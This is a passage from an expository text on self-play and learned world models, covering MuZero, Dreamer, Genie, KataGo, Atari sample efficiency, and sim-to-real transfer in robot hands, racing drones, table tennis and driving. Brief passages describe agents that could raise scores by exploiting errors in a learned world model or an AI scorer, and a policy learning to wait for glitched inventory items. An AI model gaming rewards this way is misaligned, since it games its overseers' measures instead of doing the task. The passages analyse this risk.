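| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | Not given |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

MuZero beat R2D2, the previous best program, in 42 of the 57 games. The Reanalyze version searches old positions again with the latest network, which gives it better targets without new play. (EfficientZero, a later program, built on this to learn from much less experience.)

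MuZero failed completely at some games despite its high average scores. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it scored 0, the same as random play, while human testers averaged 4,753 points. A player has to get through a long series of obstacles before scoring anything, and a learned model cannot predict a reward that the program has never found.

### Not being told the rules, and not needing a simulator

MuZero looked ahead in Go without using the rules, but its training games still ran on an exact simulator, so the common description of it as having mastered Go without the rules is only partly true.

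| Task | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Find the position after an imagined move | Given rules | Learned model |
| Exclude illegal moves during look-ahead | Given rules | Learned model |
| Recognise the end of a game during look-ahead | Given rules | Learned model |
| List the legal moves in the actual position | Given rules | Given rules |
| Carry out the moves of each training game | Given rules | Given rules |
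| Decide who won | Given rules | Given rules |

Illegal moves never occur in the stored games, so the network soon gives them very low probabilities. When a look-ahead continues past the end of a game, the network should keep predicting the same result, because the team trained it to.

With 800 look-aheads per move, a 150-move Go game involves 120,000 imagined positions. AlphaZero needs the simulator for all of them, while MuZero needs it only for the 150 moves it plays. MuZero also never has to return the simulator to an earlier position to try another move, so the method can be used in tasks where actions can't be undone. But it still played millions of training games, generated on 1,000 of Google's TPU chips for each board game, and learned from results determined by the rules.

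The designers also used their own knowledge of the rules. For chess, they gave the network the last 100 positions instead of eight, because whether a game is a draw can depend on what happened many moves earlier.

MuZero has had at least one use outside games. DeepMind reported in 2022 that a version of it reduced the data needed for YouTube videos by about 4% on average at the same quality. The program decided how strongly to compress each frame, and an attempt counted as a win if it beat the program's recent attempts. This task also had an exact simulator, because the compression software could process a video and measure the result.

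### How a model's errors grow

A long look-ahead feeds the model's predictions back into the model, so each step starts from the errors of the previous ones. Suppose each prediction adds an error of 0.01 and also enlarges the existing error by 10%:

new error = 1.1 × old error + 0.01

The error is about 0.06 after five steps, 0.57 after 20 and 11.6 after 50, so a model that is accurate one step ahead can be useless 50 steps ahead. The predicted states may also stop resembling anything in the training data, which makes further errors more likely.

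A second problem is that searching for the best move favours moves that the model overrates. Suppose 100 moves are all worth 0, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 100 estimates will be about +0.25 on average, so a program that picks that move will overrate it by about 0.25. With 10,000 possible plans, the highest estimate will average about +0.39. A larger search can therefore make the choice worse if the model stays the same.

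When the learned model overrates a move, the program plays that move in a real self-play game, and the result helps correct the model. Averaging over many look-aheads also cancels some errors. This may be why MuZero's learned model worked well in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, yet it kept pace with AlphaZero, which used the exact rules, when both had up to 10 seconds.

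In Atari, more search helped only up to about 100 look-aheads per move, after which scores levelled off and fell slightly. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect the learned model was less accurate there than in Go. These games may also need less planning, since the policy network played well with almost no search.

### Dreamer

The Dreamer programs practise inside a world model. They record real experience, train the model on it, and generate imagined sequences that start from recorded situations. A policy and a value network learn from these sequences alone. *MuDreamer* (2024) explains that Dreamer, unlike MuZero, must also rebuild the observed image from its hidden state. This makes the model keep irrelevant details, but it also lets the program learn from images when there is no reward.

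*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), published in revised form in *Nature* in 2025, introduced the third version, DreamerV3. It learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch without human data. Minecraft puts the player in a new, randomly generated world each time, and an experienced player needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond. Every copy of DreamerV3 that the researchers trained found diamonds within 100 million steps in the real game. When they removed different parts of the training signal, they found that the program depended mostly on learning to predict its observations, and less on rewards.

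In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) removed the real game from training as well. Their program, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of Minecraft that paid players had recorded, including their mouse and keyboard actions. It first learned to predict the video, then learned to imitate the players and predict rewards, and finally practised inside its own model of the game. This could matter for robots, because trial and error with a half-trained program may be dangerous.

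In a test of 1,000 one-hour episodes of the real game, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29% of episodes and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. The best imitation program built on a general vision-language model made the pickaxe in 11% and found no diamonds. Practice in the learned model helped most with the hardest steps. The method can work for a task of some 24,000 actions, such as obtaining a diamond, though not reliably.

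A program trained this way never tests its plans in the real game while it is learning, so Hafner and colleagues took precautions against the model's errors. They penalised the policy for moving away from human play, as DeepMind had done with AlphaStar. The penalty also kept the policy near situations that the recordings cover. Half of the training data came from recordings chosen because the player completed a task. The team did not use this half to train the model's predictions of the game, because the model would then have predicted success too often.

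A person also tried 16 tasks inside the learned game, such as building a wall or riding a boat. They could complete 14 in Dreamer 4's model but only five in Oasis, an earlier generated version of Minecraft, partly because placing a few blocks in Oasis could make whole structures appear that nobody had built. Dreamer 4's model still has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change. If an item tended to turn into a more valuable one, a policy could learn to wait for the change, which would be useless in the real game.

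Most video on the internet has no record of anyone's actions, so Hafner and colleagues trained a model on all 2,541 hours of video but gave it the actions for only 100 hours. This gave 85% of the benefit of having all the actions by one measure of image accuracy, and the full benefit by another. A model might therefore learn most of what it needs from ordinary video.

### Worlds generated on request

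DeepMind's Genie models apply this idea to many worlds. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), the first Genie, from 2024, learned from internet video without action labels and inferred a set of possible actions. It produced simple two-dimensional games, and Genie 2 produced three-dimensional ones. Genie 3, from 2025, turns a written description into a realistic scene that a person or program can move through at 20 to 24 frames a second.

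Genie 4 followed in October 2026. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, but that longer sessions can still contain visual inconsistencies. Getting a diamond in Minecraft takes twenty minutes, ten times as long as that limit. Google opened Genie 4 to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan on November 18 (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

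The strongest evidence that programs can learn inside generated worlds comes from models of a single game. One is Dreamer 4. Another is DIAMOND, a 2024 system that generates Atari games frame by frame so that game-playing programs can train inside them. The evidence is more preliminary for worlds generated from a description. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a DeepMind agent, based on the language model Gemini, that follows instructions in three-dimensional games. The team trained it in ordinary video games and research simulators, mostly on human play, and then placed it in realistic scenes from Genie 3. It could find its way to places it was told to reach, but the team gave examples instead of a success rate.

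The SIMA team also had the agent practise by itself, including in Genie 3 scenes. One copy of Gemini set tasks, and another watched a video of each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. In ASKA, a commercial game that the agent had not trained on, it improved until it passed 50 across a fixed set of tasks. Its scores approached those of human players and sometimes exceeded them. ASKA's own software supplied the world, so only the scoring was learned. In a Genie 3 scene the world is learned too, so the agent could raise its score by exploiting errors in either the world or the scoring. The team had adjusted the scoring instructions to agree with human preferences on a small set of videos, so the scores are more credible but still not exact.

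Ordinary self-play would also need a second player in the generated world. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, a web page that mostly describes Genie 3, lists accurate interaction between several independent agents as an unsolved research problem. It also reports that agents in Genie 3 can take only a limited range of actions and that a session lasts minutes, not hours.

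## How much experience self-play needs compared with a person

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of chess training, faster than any person has learned the game, but it played about 19 million games in that time, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime. Self-play can look fast or slow depending on whether one counts elapsed time, computation (how much work the chips did) or experience (how many games or hours the program played). Sample efficiency is the skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience, and AlphaZero's was very low.

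### Counting games and years

Silver and colleagues report AlphaZero's experience in games played. In 2019 announcements, DeepMind (January) and OpenAI (April) reported their systems' experience in years of play at normal speed.

| Learner | Experience | Elapsed time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games | 9 hours | Silver and colleagues |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million games | 12 hours | Silver and colleagues |
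| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million games | 34 hours | Silver and colleagues |
| AlphaStar, early version | Up to 200 years per agent | 14 days | DeepMind |
| OpenAI Five | About 45,000 years | 10 months | OpenAI |
| Chess professional | About 110,000 games | 30 years | Estimate, explained below |

A professional who played ten games a day for 30 years would play 109,500 games (10 × 365 × 30). AlphaZero played 44 million chess games, about 400 times as many. At an hour per game, a person would need about 5,000 years without sleep to play them. AlphaZero finished in nine hours because it took about 40 milliseconds per move and used 5,000 chips at once.

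The ratio of 400 depends heavily on its assumptions. If only tournament games count, at 100 a year, the professional plays 3,000 in 30 years and the ratio rises to nearly 15,000. Counting only the games AlphaZero played before it overtook Stockfish, which was already much stronger than any person, lowers the ratio from 400 to about 170. AlphaZero reached that point after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps, or about 19 million games if it played at a steady rate. The comparison also ignores what a professional learns from books, teachers and other people's games. AlphaZero had none of these, so it had to discover by playing some of what a chess student learns from others.

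A professional video game player who practises eight hours a day for ten years accumulates about 3.3 years of continuous play. The early AlphaStar had up to 60 times as much experience, and OpenAI Five had about 13,500 times as much. The final AlphaStar probably had more than the early one, because each learner's 16,000 simultaneous games over 44 days would amount to about 1,900 years of play if they ran at normal speed.

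### Getting more from each game of Go

Later programs showed that much of AlphaZero's computation was unnecessary. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) reports that KataGo became stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version of AlphaZero, with about one fiftieth of the computation. KataGo's training would have taken 1.4 years on a single graphics chip, compared with 74 years for ELF OpenGo. Like AlphaZero, KataGo started from random play and used no human games.

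One of Wu's improvements was to vary the amount of search. AlphaZero made 800 look-aheads for every move in its training games. Long searches give the policy better moves to learn from, but each game still gives the value estimate only one result. KataGo therefore made a full search on a random quarter of its moves and a quick one on the others. Early in training, these were 600 and 100 look-aheads, for an average of

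0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225

per move. This left time to play more games, and the network trained only on positions where the program had made a full search.

A second improvement was to learn more from each game. KataGo's network predicts the final score and who will own each point on the board, as well as who will win. If the program loses because it misjudged one corner, the errors in its ownership predictions identify that corner, which the −1 recorded for a loss cannot do alone.

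KataGo's main run took 4.2 million games, a fifth as many as AlphaZero's Go run. The comparison is approximate because some of KataGo's games were on smaller boards and Wu did not play the two programs against each other. KataGo reduced computation far more than experience, and it still played nearly 40 times as many games as the professional in the table.

### Two hours of Atari

The gap in experience has narrowed much more in Atari games, where researchers have a standard test for it. The Atari 100k benchmark allows a program 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, and the console shows 60 frames a second, so this is

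100,000 × 4 / 60 ≈ 6,700 seconds

or about 1.85 hours. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) describes this as roughly the time a person would need to become reasonably good. Scores are on the same scale as MuZero's Atari results, where 100% is a human player's score.

EfficientZero, which builds on MuZero, was the first program to beat the human scores on average after two hours of play. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) compares it with DQN, DeepMind's earlier Atari program, which had 500 times as much experience. The table also includes results from *EfficientZero V2* (2024) and *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), whose method appears as "Stabilised Q-learning".

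| Program | Experience per game | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | About 930 hours | 220% | 96% |
| EfficientZero, 2021 | 1.85 hours | 190% | 116% |
| BBF, 2023 | 1.85 hours | 225% | 92% |
| EfficientZero V2, 2024 | 1.85 hours | 243% | 129% |
| Stabilised Q-learning, 2026 | 1.85 hours | 180% | 105% |

The means are high partly because programs do extremely well at a few easy games, such as *Breakout* and *Boxing*. BBF beat the human score in only 12 of the 26 games, and the 2026 method did so in 14. The benchmark also leaves out games that need a good memory or a long search for the first reward, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. Progress seems to have slowed. The 2026 method has a lower median than EfficientZero V2, and its average over the middle half of the scores is 107%, only slightly above BBF's 105%.

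BBF, short for "Bigger, Better, Faster", gets more from its experience by training on it repeatedly. It adjusts its network eight times for every action, 32 times as often as DQN, which did so once every four actions. It also uses a much larger network. A large network trained repeatedly on the same two hours of play may start to memorise them, so BBF regularly resets part of its network and retrains it. BBF also learns to predict its own internal description of what will happen next, which gives it something to learn from even when it scores no points.

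Programs like these use extra computation to make up for limited experience. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, tested this in a version of BBF with fewer adjustments per action. Averaging the estimates of five networks raised the middle-half score from 84% to 96% and took about eight times as much computation. Making a single network about five times as large took 14 times as much computation and lowered the score to 72%, so the benefit depended on how the extra computation was used.

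World models do not guarantee sample efficiency either. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND had median scores of only 47% and 37% in the 2026 comparison.

### What people know before they start

Comparing hours of play favours people, because a program that starts with random weights has to learn to see as well as to play. A person already knows that a ladder is for climbing and that falling into a pit is probably bad.

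Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested how much players' prior knowledge matters. They changed the graphics of a simple game with ladders, enemies and a goal so that players could no longer recognise various things, without changing the underlying game. People finished the original in about two minutes, but some of the changes raised this to more than 20. General expectations, such as that distinct objects are important and that things that look alike behave alike, mattered a great deal.

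A tenfold slowdown is large but much smaller than the ratio of 400 for chess. The experiment probably understates the value of prior knowledge, because even in the disguised game people knew that there was a goal and that pressing keys would move something. It also measured knowledge that matters less in chess, such as how to recognise a ladder.

People may also learn differently. Tsividis and colleagues found in *Human Learning in Atari* (2017) that people learned to play several Atari games well in minutes, while the best programs of the time needed hundreds of hours. Their later explanation, as summarised in *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025), is that people form a theory of what causes what in a game and use it to explore and plan. Someone who dies on touching a skull will avoid every skull from then on, while a network that changes its weights in small steps may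 need to die many times to learn this. Tsividis and colleagues built a program called EMPA that learns a game's rules in a language for describing video games. This language already contains many of the ideas a player needs, so EMPA, like a person, starts with some knowledge.

*PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared people with two standard reinforcement-learning methods on simple video games written by a language model. Twenty people played eight of the games for 100 seconds each, with instructions that explained only the controls. The two methods trained on the same games for up to 100 million steps.

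At least one of the two methods matched the average human score in six of the eight games, all but *Caveflyer* and *VVVVVV*. This took a million steps in a copy of *Flappy Bird* and 81 million in *CoinRun*. If the games ran at 60 steps a second for people, their 100 seconds of play came to 6,000 steps, so the programs needed about 170 times as much experience as people in *Flappy Bird* and 13,500 times as much in *CoinRun*.

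The programs did much better in elapsed time. At the average speeds Truong and colleagues report for each method, a million steps takes about 15 seconds and 81 million about four minutes. The comparison is limited because some participants had probably played similar games before, and the team did not tune the methods for each game or choose them for sample efficiency. Still, it shows that a program can need thousands of times as much experience as a person and finish training within minutes.

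### Learning an unfamiliar game

Julian Togelius and colleagues proposed a stricter test, described in NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*. A program would have to learn a new game in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours, without earlier exposure to the game or massive simulation. According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, they suggest using the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store. *AI GameStore* (2026) similarly proposes giving programs and typical players the same amount of play in a wide range of games made for people.

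Language models can now solve small puzzle games they have not seen before, although Togelius and colleagues wrote that a model facing an unseen game will almost certainly fail. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. When Chollet (2026) introduced it in March, people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. By November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 scored 100% and models from Google and Anthropic scored above 97%.

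These scores depend on experience as well as success. For each level that a program completes, *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) explains, the score uses the square of

human actions / program's actions

so a program that takes twice as many actions as people earns a quarter of the credit. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In these games, then, a machine can already learn from less experience than a typical adult.

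That result came from a setup that preserved the model's earlier reasoning. When the model had to rely on notes it chose to keep, its best score was 62.7%. The games are also small and predictable, with fixed goals, so the results do not show that a model could learn a large commercial game in tens of hours.

GPT-6 Astra came to these games after training on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, rather than learning them through self-play from random weights. Its advantage in sample efficiency therefore holds only if that earlier training is left out. Leaving out earlier experience also favours a human adult over AlphaZero. Counting only experience of the game is reasonable when teaching a new task to an existing person or model, but someone who has to build the learner needs to count the earlier training too.

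### When experience is expensive

The difference in experience hardly matters for a board game. Simulating the rules takes very little compute, losing does no harm, and a program can play 44 million games in a working day. KataGo's greater efficiency mattered mainly because it let people without thousands of chips train a strong program.

Outside a simulator, a task may be impossible if it needs too many trials. Running 44 million trials would cost $440,000 at one cent each, or $440 million at $10 each. If each trial took a minute on a single machine, they would take 84 years.

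At one action per second, the 100,000 actions of the Atari benchmark would take about 28 hours, while DQN's 50 million would take more than a year and a half. Cutting the experience needed by a factor of 500 can therefore make a task practical to learn, even if the learning requires more computation. The learner would still make its early mistakes in the real world, and in some tasks even one mistake is unacceptable.

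## Robots: when the simulator is only approximately right

A robot can make its early mistakes in a simulator, where crashes and dropped objects do no damage. But while a chess or Go program trains on exactly the game it will be tested on, a robot's simulator only approximates the physical world, so a policy may come to depend on details that the simulator gets wrong. Moving a policy trained in a simulator onto a physical machine is called sim-to-real transfer, and the differences that make it hard are known as the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) surveys the problem.

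Friction and contact are hard to calculate, motors respond late, parts wear out and cameras produce blurred, noisy images. Even small differences between the simulator and the real robot can matter. A racing drone at 100 km/h travels 28 centimetres in a hundredth of a second, so a simulator that leaves out a delay of that length puts the drone in the wrong place as it approaches a gate 1.5 metres wide.

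Many robots that train in simulation have no opponent, so they do not use self-play in the strict sense, but they depend on the simulator just as much as self-play does.

### A cart that brakes too late

Suppose a cart drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second. It earns more reward the closer it stops to the wall, and a large penalty if it hits it. Once the cart locks its wheels, it slides a distance of

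d = v² / (2 μ g)

where v is its speed, g is gravity (9.81 m/s²) and μ measures the friction between wheels and floor. The simulator uses μ = 0.5, which gives a distance of 0.41 metres. On the real floor μ is 0.4, and the cart slides 0.51 metres.

| Stage of training | Distance from the wall when braking starts | Result in the simulator | Result on the real floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.60 m | Stops 0.19 m short | Stops 0.09 m short |
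| Later | 0.52 m | Stops 0.11 m short | Stops 0.01 m short |
| Finished | 0.41 m | Stops just short | Hits the wall at 0.9 m/s |

Further training raised the policy's score in the simulator but made it crash on the real floor. The early policy had worked there only because it had not yet learned to use all the simulated friction. A billion more simulated stops would not help, because every one would use the same friction coefficient, μ = 0.5. Learned world models cause the same problem when a search favours moves whose value the model overestimates.

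### Randomising the simulator

Domain randomisation trains the policy in many slightly different simulators. If friction varies between 0.3 and 0.6 from one episode to the next and the cart cannot detect the current value, it must start braking 0.68 metres from the wall to be safe. On the real floor it then stops 0.17 metres short. The method needs no data from the real floor, but it requires extra training and makes the policy conservative. It also gives no protection if the true value lies outside the range.

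The best-known test of this method is a robot hand built to solve a Rubik's Cube, described in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019). Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn. The hand's policy, which OpenAI trained entirely in simulation, had to make the turns without dropping the cube.

People had previously chosen the ranges for such training by hand, but Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice. Training began in a single simulator, set to values measured on the real hand. The program then repeatedly set one quantity, such as the size of the cube, to the edge of its current range and tested the policy there. It widened the range if the policy did well and narrowed it if the policy did badly. By the end, the cube's mass varied from 36 to 158 grams and gravity from 6 to 14 m/s².

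They first measured the effect on an easier task, in which the hand turned a block to a series of up to 50 target positions. Each policy had ten trials on the real hand.

| Ranges | Training time | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Widened automatically | 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Widened automatically, larger run | Months | 46.7 | 32.0 |

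The first two policies performed almost equally well in simulation, but one did about five times as well as the other on the real hand, so simulator scores alone could not have shown which to use.

For the cube test, the team had the hand apply a fixed scramble to a solved cube, which is as hard as solving a scrambled one. The scramble took 43 steps: 26 quarter turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube. The best policy completed at least half of the steps in six of ten trials and all of them in two. It used sensors inside the cube that measured how far each face had turned. When it used cameras for this instead, it reached the halfway point twice and never finished. Nearly all scrambles need fewer than 26 turns, so the hand would do better on a typical one, but it was far from reliable.

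The cube policy trained for several months on 64 graphics chips and about 29,000 processor cores, accumulating roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

Randomisation made an even clearer difference to vision. One network estimated the cube's orientation from camera images. When it trained on simulated images without random changes in lighting, colours and camera position, its average error was 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. With randomisation, the error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images.

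### Measuring the machine

An engineer could instead measure the friction of the real floor and enter that value, 0.4, in the simulator. The cart can then brake late and still stop in time. But the measurement takes work, and it goes out of date when the wheels wear or the floor gets wet.

Akkaya and colleagues sent the same commands to the real and simulated hands and found that the fingers moved differently. On the real hand, the two outer joints of a finger do not bend by equal amounts, so the team added a tendon and pulleys to each simulated finger and adjusted them until the movements matched. This improved performance considerably. However, a block-turning policy from the team's earlier work, which had averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand, averaged only 4.0 when they ran it again. They presumed that later changes to the hardware and the simulation were responsible.

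Measurement also can't correct for effects the simulator can't represent. A Rubik's Cube is slightly elastic, and its 26 pieces press and rub against one another. Akkaya and colleagues thought the cube was impossible to simulate accurately and relied on randomisation instead.

### Learning a correction from real data

Suppose that in a few test stops from the same speed, the real cart slides 0.10 metres further than the simulator predicts. Engineers can add 0.10 metres to the prediction at that speed, whether the cause is friction, a slow brake or both. This correction requires accurately recorded real trials, and it may be wrong at other speeds.

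Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, used this method. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained its policy in simulation for 50 minutes on one workstation. They rewarded the policy for getting closer to the next gate and for keeping that gate in the camera's view. The drone then flew the real track three times, about 50 seconds in total, while a motion-capture system recorded its exact position.

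Kaufmann and colleagues used these flights to learn two corrections. The first described how the drone's estimates of its position and speed drifted from the true values. These errors were partly random, so the simulator drew a new sample of them for each training flight. The second predicted how the real drone's acceleration differed from the simulated one. The team added both corrections to the simulator and trained the policy further, for a fifth as many steps as in the original training.

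Swift then raced three human champions, who had practised on the track for a week. Each race was three laps through seven gates.

| Opponent | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |

Swift also recorded the fastest race, by half a second. It was slower than its opponent in only two of its ten losses. It hit a gate in four, and collided with the other drone, which it could not detect, in the other four.

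To find out how much the real data contributed, Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with other methods in a simulator whose physics or sensing differed from the conditions in which those methods had been set up. Swift finished in every setting. None of the alternatives, including a policy trained with domain randomisation, completed a lap once the conditions changed. The team acknowledge that this comparison was not entirely fair, since only Swift had real flight data. When they gave the other methods the same data on sensing errors, those methods got further round the track, but only Swift completed it reliably.

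Fifty seconds of flight were enough because Swift only had to race on that track. A different hall or a change in the lighting could make its vision fail.

### Adapting while running

A cart can brake gently for a moment, use how quickly it slows down to estimate the friction, and then choose when to brake fully. It needs no friction measurements in advance and can adapt to a wet floor. But the policy needs memory and training in many different conditions, and it has to start acting before it has identified the current ones.

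OpenAI's hand learned to do this without specific training for it. Its network had a memory, which Akkaya and colleagues studied in 10,000 simulated trials. The first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which took about 4 seconds. When the team erased the memory partway through, the hand slowed again and then recovered. When they disabled a joint, failures jumped and then gradually declined.

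They also trained a second network to predict the cube's properties from the memory's contents. After a few seconds of handling, it could predict with over 80% accuracy whether the cube was larger than average, but it did little better than chance on the cube's mass. Size probably matters more than mass for turning a face. On the real hand, the policy seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial, before it had gathered this information. Adaptation therefore cannot replace the other methods for a machine that must not fail on its first attempt.

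### Drone racing since Swift

Swift flew on its developers' own track, where they used motion capture to collect data. In April 2025, an independently organised contest in Abu Dhabi banned both motion capture and precise measurements of the course. A team from Delft University of Technology won, as Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) report in *MonoRace*.

The Delft team's drone had one camera and a very small network, with three layers of 64 neurons, that set the motor power 500 times a second. They trained it mainly with domain randomisation, varying most of the drone's physical properties by 40% to 50%. They handled errors in vision separately, and during the event they trained several networks that balanced speed and safety differently. These choices may explain why randomisation worked for them when it failed in Kaufmann and colleagues' comparison. The most reliable network completed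 88% of its 43 flights, and its best time for two laps was about 23 seconds. The fastest took 16.56 seconds and had trained with narrower ranges for several properties, though its rewards also differed.

The team still needed data from real flights. A crash or repair could shift the camera by a couple of degrees. To correct for this, they flew a lap with a safe network and adjusted the camera angles in software until the predicted outlines of the gates matched the recorded images. In simulation, this recovered the angles to within about one degree.

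The drone beat three world champions in a knockout tournament. None of them recorded a finishing time against it, and neither did the drone in the final. The team's simulator predicted lap times well but crashes poorly, because it did not reproduce the vision errors that caused some crashes. Two other crashes happened because the forces exceeded what the drone's acceleration sensor could measure.

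People won the next contest, in January 2026. DroneDJ (2026) reports that the world champion, Minchan Kim, and a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute had each won four races when the drone clipped a gate in the ninth. The drone had also set the fastest autonomous lap of the championship, according to Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI* (2026). The best drones and the best pilots now seem closely matched, and the drones lose more often because they crash than because they are slower.

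### Table tennis

In table tennis, the robot also has to predict the path of a spinning ball and control how it leaves the racket. Sony's robot Ace uses nine cameras to locate the ball and three more to measure its spin. Sony AI (2026) announced that Ace won three of five matches against elite players in April 2025. Gizmodo reported that it lost both of its matches against professionals.

Ace improved a great deal within a year. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists matches against eight professionals between February and April 2026, and Ace beat seven of them at least once. Four of the eight played only in internal matches without outside umpires. The other four included Miyuu Kihara, ranked 26th in the world in women's singles, and the Olympic silver medallist Miu Hirano. Ace won every match against these two, half against Igarashi and a third against Ryuzaki. Hirano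 guessed that Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men.

The players had not faced Ace before, so they had little chance to look for weaknesses. KataGo also looked unbeatable until someone searched for weaknesses in its play.

Ace learned to return balls in simulation, but some of the shots it practised against were recorded in its matches with people. Self-play supplies stronger opponents automatically, whereas Ace's developers had to find stronger human players and record how they hit the ball. They also used the match data to improve the simulator's models of the ball's flight and its contact with the table and racket. Each model combined physical formulas with a learned correction. *Bridging the sim2real gap in the table tennis robot* (2026) likewise found that a network trained on real ball flights led to more successful returns than a physics-based predictor.

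The team searched for good serving motions in simulation and then tried them on the robot. Varying the ball toss in the simulator greatly reduced the number of motions they had to discard. Some of the new Ace's improvement came from stronger motors and lighter parts rather than from learning.

### Which skills transfer

Flying transfers well from simulators to real drones because a flying drone touches nothing, and a few equations describe most of its motion. The drone also corrects itself hundreds of times a second, so a small error in the simulator leads to a small change in the path. Walking involves contact, but mostly between a few hard feet and the ground, and a robot that places one foot badly can often recover with the next step.

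*PACE* (2025) trained a humanoid robot to play table tennis in a simulator that treated each ankle as a simple chain of joints, while the real ankle uses parallel rods. An existing conversion between the two works well for walking. It works less well for table tennis, because a small error at the ankle becomes a large one at the racket and the robot cannot correct a shot after hitting it. In a test on the real robot, a machine served 31 balls, all within the range used in training. The robot reached 29 and successfully returned 19, a lower rate than in simulation. *PACE* also attributes the gap to motor behaviour that the simulator left out and to its inexact model of contact.

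Handling objects is harder still, because a millimetre can decide whether a finger touches an object at all, or whether it grips or slips, and everything that follows depends on the result. Soft objects are also harder to describe. Six numbers give the position and orientation of a rigid block, but a crumpled shirt can take thousands, and it folds differently depending on its fabric and how damp it is. If designers do not know how the simulator is wrong, they cannot know what to randomise.

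### Driving among people

The physics of ordinary driving is fairly easy to simulate. Other drivers are harder to simulate, because they follow local customs and make mistakes. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that driving is also not a zero-sum game, since everyone benefits from avoiding a crash. Self-play is therefore not guaranteed to produce a good driver, and copies of the same agent may settle on conventions that people do not share, as they did in Hanabi.

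*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment. Its simulator, Gigaflow, filled roads with copies of one policy, which drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres and learned without human driving data. The policy still did well on standard driving benchmarks. In a long test among its own copies, it went more than 3 million kilometres between collisions or departures from the road.

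People in the United States drive about 800,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, and one estimate for San Francisco is a crash every 24,800 kilometres, according to *Building reliable sim driving agents*. These figures do not show that the policy drives more safely than people, because the other drivers in its long test behaved exactly as it had learned to expect. Gigaflow also gives the policy the positions of cars and lanes, so it never has to detect them itself. *TerraZero* (2026) adds that the policy trained only on artificial maps and that all the vehicles handled alike.

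A team that hopes to run self-driving cars in Tartu, Estonia, tried a similar approach in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026). Different reward settings produced the variety of driving styles they wanted, but their policies fell short of Gigaflow's results and behaved differently from human drivers in some ways.

Other researchers keep self-play close to human driving, much as Diplodocus stayed close to human play in Diplomacy. *TerraZero* describes one method that penalizes the policy for departing from recorded driving and another that compares the policy with a separate reference model. The first may prevent the policy from finding better ways to drive, and the second requires maintaining an extra model. The title of *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) suggests that a small amount of human data may be enough to make self-play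 produce human-like driving.

Commercial robotaxis have relied on long experience of real roads as well as on simulation. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, announced in July 2025 that its cars had driven 100 million miles (about 160 million kilometres) without a human at the wheel. Gigaflow's policy covered ten times that distance in training, but the two kinds of kilometre provide different evidence. If a car crashes on average once every 800,000 kilometres, its chance of driving d kilometres without a crash is about

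e^(−d / 800,000)

The average American driver would have a 5% chance of covering 2.4 million kilometres without a crash. If a car does so on real roads, that is fairly strong evidence that it crashes less often than the average American driver, at least on roads like those. The same distance in a simulator supports that conclusion only if the simulated people behave like real ones, and checking that requires data from real roads.

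## Self-play for language models, with code and proofs checked by machine

An essay or argument written by a language model often has no result as definite as a collision in a driving simulator. A model that trains on its own output therefore needs a substitute for winning and losing.

### Why two copies need a referee

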